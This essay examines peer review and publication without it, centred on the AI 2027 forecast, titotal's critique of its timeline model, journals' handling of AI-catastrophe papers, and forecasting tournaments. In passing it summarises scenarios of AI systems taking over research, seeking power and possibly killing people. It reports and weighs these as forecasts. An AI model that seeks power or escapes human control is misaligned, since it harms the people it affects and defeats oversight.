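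Frankel and Kasy's conclusion weakens when they assume the journal has a different purpose. If the journal aims to publish results as close as possible to the truth, the rule can reverse and favor unsurprising results. Expected results also become more valuable if more studies will follow. A precise finding of no harm can stop regulators from overreacting to a later, noisier study that happens to find harm. This benefit disappears if the later study is precise enough to settle the question, or so noisy that nobody will pay attention to it.

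The model also assumes at first that a study's stated error can be trusted. But if a paper reports that the solvent makes kidney disease a hundred times more common, readers may suspect that the records are wrong, and a smaller estimate could change their minds more. The American Economic Association, in an article about the research, accepts that a result needs justification if it departs radically from a well-supported consensus. Frankel told the association that reformers who want to stop journals from selecting papers by their results "have to be careful", because gatekeepers can do some good by directing attention to surprising findings.

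Frankel and Kasy's conclusions concern what journals should do, and they did not try to explain what real editors do. One way to ease the conflict would be to give different outlets different jobs. Kasy (2021), in *Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands*, considers such a system, along with journals for null results and replications. One outlet could publish every sound study for researchers who want to pool them, while another selected the surprising ones for people with decisions to make. Everyone would then know that a rejection by the second outlet did not reflect badly on a study.

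### Whether papers need review before publication

Heesen and Bright would go further and abolish review before publication. Researchers would post papers online when they thought them ready, as many physicists and mathematicians already do. Other researchers would comment, and authors could post revised versions. Journals would still exist, but they would choose from papers already public, so an editor who rejected a paper could no longer keep it from readers.

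Heesen and Bright argue that peer review takes up a great deal of researchers' time and delays publication. The delay matters more than usual if a paper contains a correct warning. But they find little evidence that review sorts good work from bad. They point to low agreement between reviewers, and to research showing that papers in prestigious journals overstate effects more and are retracted more often, though prominent papers also attract more scrutiny. They also argue that reviewers rarely catch fraud, because reviewers read a description of the research and do not repeat it.

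Heesen and Bright doubt that supporters of unconventional ideas would gain most from abolishing prepublication review. Scientists would still want colleagues to cite them, give them prizes and build on their work. Someone who depends on toxicologists for recognition has a reason to avoid annoying them, whether they are reviewers or just readers. The epidemiologist could post her solvent study without reviewers' permission, but other scientists would not have to take it seriously.

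Heesen and Bright are least sure about two other effects. The first is on outsiders, such as journalists and officials, who rely on peer review because they cannot judge a paper themselves. Heesen and Bright reply that people already trust peer review too much. The arithmetic supports this for extreme claims, since an extreme claim accepted by a journal that takes 20% of true ones and 10% of false ones still has a 90% chance of being false. They suggest that a journal could give its approval later, after many specialists had responded, when it would mean more.

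The other worry is that famous researchers would get even more attention. In an essay for the same journal's website, Bright and Heesen describe how advantages build on themselves, for example on social media, where people with many followers gain new ones more easily. A leading journal can now bring an unknown author to the whole field's attention. Without that help, a famous scientist's false alarm might spread widely while a junior researcher's correct warning went unread. Heesen and Bright answer that peer review may favour famous authors too, and that nobody knows which system favours them more.

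*Peer review may not be such a bad idea* (2022) replies that they left out the cost of changing systems, some ways review before publication helps avoid bias, and the harm from publishing many more papers. Desmond (2024) raises a related objection in *Gatekeeping should be conserved in the open science era*. Desmond estimates that researchers published almost 9,000 articles a day in 2023, so readers need some shortcut for choosing among them. If editors stop providing one, readers will turn to citation counts or search rankings, which have their own hierarchies and gatekeepers. Desmond sets aside whether scientists would learn more or less as a result, so this objection concerns fairness more than truth.

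Arvan and colleagues suggest a way to keep specialist judgement without letting specialists veto a paper. A public site would show two average scores for each paper, one from recognised experts in the subject and one from everybody. A large gap could mean that an organised group had flooded the site with reviews, or that outsiders had noticed a mistake the whole specialty shared. Extreme claims would probably produce such gaps often, and readers would have to look at the reviewers' reasons as well as the scores to tell which explanation was right.

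Much depends on whether anyone would write the reviews. Arvan and colleagues concede that they have only anecdotes about how much papers are discussed before journal publication, and Lisi's and Mochizuki's papers were unusually interesting. They propose a trial in one specialty, in which a website would invite public reviews of randomly chosen new manuscripts. Researchers would then track the papers, judging them mainly by citations and by whether later work supported or criticized them. Repeating a sample of the studies would be a better test, and it could show how often true and false extreme claims are each approved, the figures still missing from the likelihood-ratio rule.

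## The dispute over AI forecasts published without peer review

Many AI forecasters already work much as Heesen and Bright recommend, by posting their forecasts online and letting others criticise them afterwards. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which a small group called the AI Futures Project released in April 2025. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and become far more capable than humans. Whether they then kill everyone depends on what governments do. The group published five research appendices and a set of computer simulations with the story. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks.

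### The critique of the timeline model

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The critique examined only the simulations that forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

One of the two forecasting methods started from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forecasters put the horizon for 80% success at 15 minutes in early 2025. They gave about 40% probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which the first doubling of the horizon takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. However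 many doublings there are, together they can never take longer than:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

On this curve, the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. One reader reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and half of the runs still produced a superhuman coder by 2035.

The forecasters justified the curve partly by arguing that longer tasks need fewer new skills, so an AI that can do a month's work is close to doing two months' work. titotal doubted this, because an amateur can often finish a week-long job by following tutorials, but a year-long job takes experience. METR's data could not settle the disagreement, because there were only 11 data points and titotal could fit two different accelerating curves to them about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite horizon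 and the other reached a few months.

The supposedly ordinary exponential curve, which had about another 40% of the probability, also sped up, because the simulation assumed that AI would increasingly help with AI research. When titotal applied that assumption to past years, it implied that AI progress was already 66% faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had estimated 3% to 30%.

The forecast's presentation also had problems. The second method appeared to rest on a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI engineering tasks, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Two of the scenario's authors had shared a graph online as its prediction, but the graph did not come from the model. titotal wrongly accused the forecasters of leaving the chosen dates out of their write-up, and corrected this after finding the dates in a table.

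Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, paid titotal $500 for finding errors. They agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, withdrew one of their arguments for the superexponential curve and promised clearer explanations. But they still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility, and called their model the least bad one available. They first said that the critique would not change their median forecast much, but later edited their reply to say that it might.

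### Cowen's demand and the replies

In *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen took the critique as vindication of his long-standing view that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling".

Cowen had been pressing for models since at least April 2023. New Savanna's *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023) records that he wrote a post that month, with a title ending in "Model this!", in response to a paper claiming that natural selection favours AIs over humans. In 2023 he also said that nobody had produced a model of existential risk from AI in about two decades of serious discussion, whereas people worried about epidemics or climate change had models that others could test against data.

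Others replied that models did exist. Ajeya Cotra had estimated when computers powerful enough for human-level AI would become affordable, and Tom Davidson had modelled how quickly AI might then improve. Both models end with a transformed economy and do not show that AI would kill anyone. Joseph Carlsmith had addressed that risk by dividing the case for catastrophe into six steps and giving each a probability. His argument was explicit enough for a critic to dispute any step, but the probabilities were his own judgements, so they did not meet Cowen's demand for a test against data.

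Cowen asks for both a formal model and submission to a journal, and *AI 2027* provided only the model. titotal could find its faults because the equations and code were public. But the formal modelling also made the forecast look more solid than it was. titotal objected less to rough models than to people treating them as rigorous research and basing life decisions on them.

In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted many of titotal's points but thought Cowen's conclusion absurd. "This is the peer! This is the review!" he wrote. The forecasters had posted their work, an outsider had criticized it in detail, and they had begun to fix it. He also thought titotal was holding a forecast to the standards of physics. He argued that people have to make decisions about AI with or without a rigorous model, and he knew of no better attempt.

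Defenders of journals answered that an editor would have obtained similar criticism before publication, from anonymous reviewers the authors had not chosen. The authors would then have had to satisfy the editor. Most readers lacked the time or knowledge to check the appendices, and many will never see the critique.

### Whether reviewers would have caught the faults

Finding some of the faults did not require rare expertise. titotal claimed only some familiarity with AI, and high-school algebra is enough to show that the curve reaches infinity. A careful reviewer could also have asked why the code did not use a curve that appeared in the write-up.

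But many people had already had a chance to notice the problems. The authors said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text, though some saw only parts of it. Another blogger had experimented with the simulation code before titotal and found the superexponential curve suspicious enough to set its probability to about zero, but admitted in *The practical value of flawed models* to having missed many of the other problems. titotal's critique was almost as long as the documentation it criticised, and far longer than a typical journal review. Reviewers at *Nature* had also missed the faulty Uzbek data in the climate damage paper.

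Journal review would therefore probably have caught some of the faults, but not all. Its clearer advantage is that an editor could have demanded corrections before a million people had visited the site, whereas titotal's critique came about eleven weeks after the scenario was published.

Public criticism also depends on fame. titotal had planned to ignore *AI 2027* and criticized it only because it kept spreading, with one video about it reaching millions of views. Mowshowitz concluded that anyone who wants review should earn it by attracting views. *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse* (dynomight, 2025) praised the exchange as better than the usual journal process, in which authors hide weaknesses from a few distracted reviewers. A commenter replied that machine learning already relies heavily on public criticism, and that nobody writes long posts about papers that barely got into a conference.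 An obscure forecast posted online may get no scrutiny at all, which is bad for readers if it is wrong and for its author if it is right. Peer review at least forces a few experts to read obscure work.

### Whether journals exclude predictions of catastrophe

Some people say that forecasters like these have to publish without peer review because journals won't accept their conclusions. In *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced*, funnyfranco (2025) argued that academics cannot say that AI will inevitably cause human extinction, because they reward only work on problems they can measure and solve. The essay compared this to physicists' early resistance to quantum mechanics. The comparison is poor because academic physicists developed the theory and accepted it after testing it.

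Peer-reviewed journals do publish papers on existential risk from AI. For *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large indexes of academic literature and found 233 entries, which they narrowed to 81 peer-reviewed papers by removing duplicates and reading the abstracts, then the full texts. They found bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of when a catastrophe would become unavoidable, although they had expected the journals to enforce rigorous standards. One paper simply stipulated that an AI would develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality.

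This is evidence against the idea that journals refuse all alarming claims about AI, and against the idea that peer review reliably removes weak ones. However, Bareis and colleagues are critics who want attention to move from extinction to how companies and governments use AI now, and other readers might judge the same papers more favorably. The Bareis review does not refute funnyfranco's narrower complaint, because a paper can discuss a risk of extinction without calling extinction inevitable.

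A list of published papers cannot show the rejection rate. A list of about 80 papers, for example, could represent half of 160 submissions or 2% of 4,000. No journal appears to have released acceptance rates for predictions of AI catastrophe, or for comparable papers with reassuring conclusions. Open conference archives include rejected papers, but most of the submissions are technical work.

### One paper's route to publication

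The Polish economist Jakub Growiec has described what happened to one such paper, *The Economics of p(doom)*, which he and Klaus Prettner posted online in March 2025. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will lead to human extinction or a similar disaster. Growiec and Prettner concluded that current work on AI safety was ["vastly insufficient"](Growiec and Prettner (2025)) for the size of the risk, and that in most circumstances even a very small chance of extinction would justify spending more on prevention.

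Seven journals rejected the paper without sending it to reviewers. One of them, *Futures*, which specialises in the study of possible futures, said the topic was outside its scope. An eighth sent the paper to two referees and then rejected it. The referees objected that the probabilities were subjective and lacked empirical support. Growiec replied that nobody can measure how often humanity loses control of a superhuman AI, and that the argument did not depend on any particular probability.

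*Economic Modelling* then published the paper in 2026, according to Growiec's list of publications. His article *Existential risk from transformative AI* had appeared in another economics journal in 2024. A later review like that of Bareis and colleagues would count *The Economics of p(doom)* as one published paper and would not record the eight rejections before it.

Eight rejections are not very unusual, even without prejudice. If every journal accepted 20% of submissions at random, about 17% of papers would fail at their first eight journals. Authors who have a bad experience are also more likely to write about it. Another researcher told Growiec that about ten of their papers on transformative AI had passed peer review, after many rejections.

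Growiec suspected that the thought of extinction frightens editors. The reasons that editors and referees gave could be explained equally well by economics journals' dislike of theory without data. Growiec himself has said that reviewers hate unfamiliar setups and that small changes to established models are much easier to publish. An equally speculative paper predicting that AI will bring lasting prosperity might face the same objections. Comparing how journals treat the two kinds of paper would show whether an alarming conclusion affects the chance of publication.

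### Other reasons to avoid journals

Speed is the most obvious reason to publish forecasts without peer review. If time horizons double every 4.5 months, they grow almost ninefold in 14 months, roughly the time between the first posting of Growiec and Prettner's paper and the release of its replication files in May 2026. By then, a scenario that begins in 2025 would have lost much of its value as a forecast, while a theoretical argument about how much to spend on safety would have lost much less.

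Sometimes most of the delay comes before peer review. Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024, submitted their article in August 2025, and published it in January 2026, so only five of the sixteen months came after submission. Researchers can also post a paper and submit it to a journal at the same time, as Growiec and Prettner did, so the need for speed doesn't explain why someone would never submit.

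Suitable reviewers may be hard to find. dynomight estimated that it would take at least a couple of weeks to form an opinion of *AI 2027* worth having, and few reviewers spend that long on a paper. Many people who know the subject well had probably already read drafts, which would make it harder to find the independent specialists Thorstad wanted.

Few journals would print a month-by-month story about the end of the world. But the timeline model was a separate document with about 300 lines of code, and the forecasters could have submitted it to a forecasting journal. That they didn't is only weak evidence against the forecast.

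### How the forecasts have fared

Organisers of forecasting tournaments eventually compare the predictions with what happened, a check that neither reviewers nor bloggers can offer. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 89 experts. By mid-2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall.

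Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that occurred, and experts had given 24.6%. The experts were less wrong, but one burst of progress can raise scores on several benchmarks at once, so the questions do not provide many separate tests of accuracy.

The AI Futures Project has repeatedly revised its forecasts, in both directions. The milestones differ slightly. One, the "Automated Coder", is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

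| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | March 2027 in the scenario |
| June 2025 | Superhuman coder | Medians of 2029 and 2030 in Lifland's two revised models |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median is late 2029 |
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier than before |
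| November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |

The early 2026 figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The last row comes from its November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, whose authors all shared that view. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. The return to 2027 is a new forecast, so it does not show that the original model was right.

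METR's measurements are a better test. In March 2025, METR put the time horizon for 50% success at about one hour. In November 2026, it reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached up to 27 hours. That is nearly five doublings in 20 months, while METR's older trend of doubling every seven months would have produced about three. A steady 4.5-month doubling time would have produced between four and five, and the superexponential curve between five and six, even without the extra help from AI research. The comparison is rough because METR used newer and harder tasks for the later figure, but progress has been much closer to the *AI 2027* curves than to the older trend.

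titotal's objections to the model can still be correct. A badly justified curve may pass close to the right answer, and several of the alternatives that titotal drew also predicted rapid progress. The scenario's date for a superhuman coder is still three months away.

Kokotajlo also had an earlier success with *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast he posted in 2021. Scott Alexander later wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that a reader could mistake the forecast for a somewhat garbled but reasonable history of the years that followed. However, Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, and people are more likely to remember an old forecast if it turned out well.

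### Progress and catastrophe

None of these results tests the prediction that AI will kill large numbers of people. Participants in the tournament also forecast that risk, with catastrophe defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years and extinction as a population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median forecasts.

| AI risk | Superforecasters | AI experts |
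|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2100, among those who answered a follow-up survey | 0.225% | 2% |
| The same people's estimate if human-level AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

The last two rows show that even if superforecasters became certain that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction would be only 1%. Most of their disagreement with the experts is about what such an AI would do.

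If no catastrophe happens by 2030, that will be very weak evidence for the superforecasters over the experts, with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.003. For dates after 2030, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of risk, but nobody knows whether people who are good at predicting other people's forecasts are also more accurate about catastrophes.

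A good record on ordinary questions does not show that a forecaster's estimates of extinction risk are reliable either, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The essay compares a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better. The essay argues from this that governments should not rely on high estimates of extinction risk. The same argument is just as good a reason to doubt very low estimates, such as the superforecasters' one-in-a-million estimate for extinction by 2030.

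Forecasters could test one of Carlsmith's six steps sooner, on a smaller scale. He gave a 65% chance that building AI systems capable of strategic planning would become possible and affordable by 2070. After multiplying in the other five steps, he reached about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe. Even if such systems already existed, his other estimates would put the chance at only about 7.7%. He gave about a 14% chance of reaching the fourth step, in which some of these systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than a trillion dollars of damage. Forecasters could predict smaller incidents of this kind, with dates and amounts of damage, and find out within a few years who had judged the danger better.
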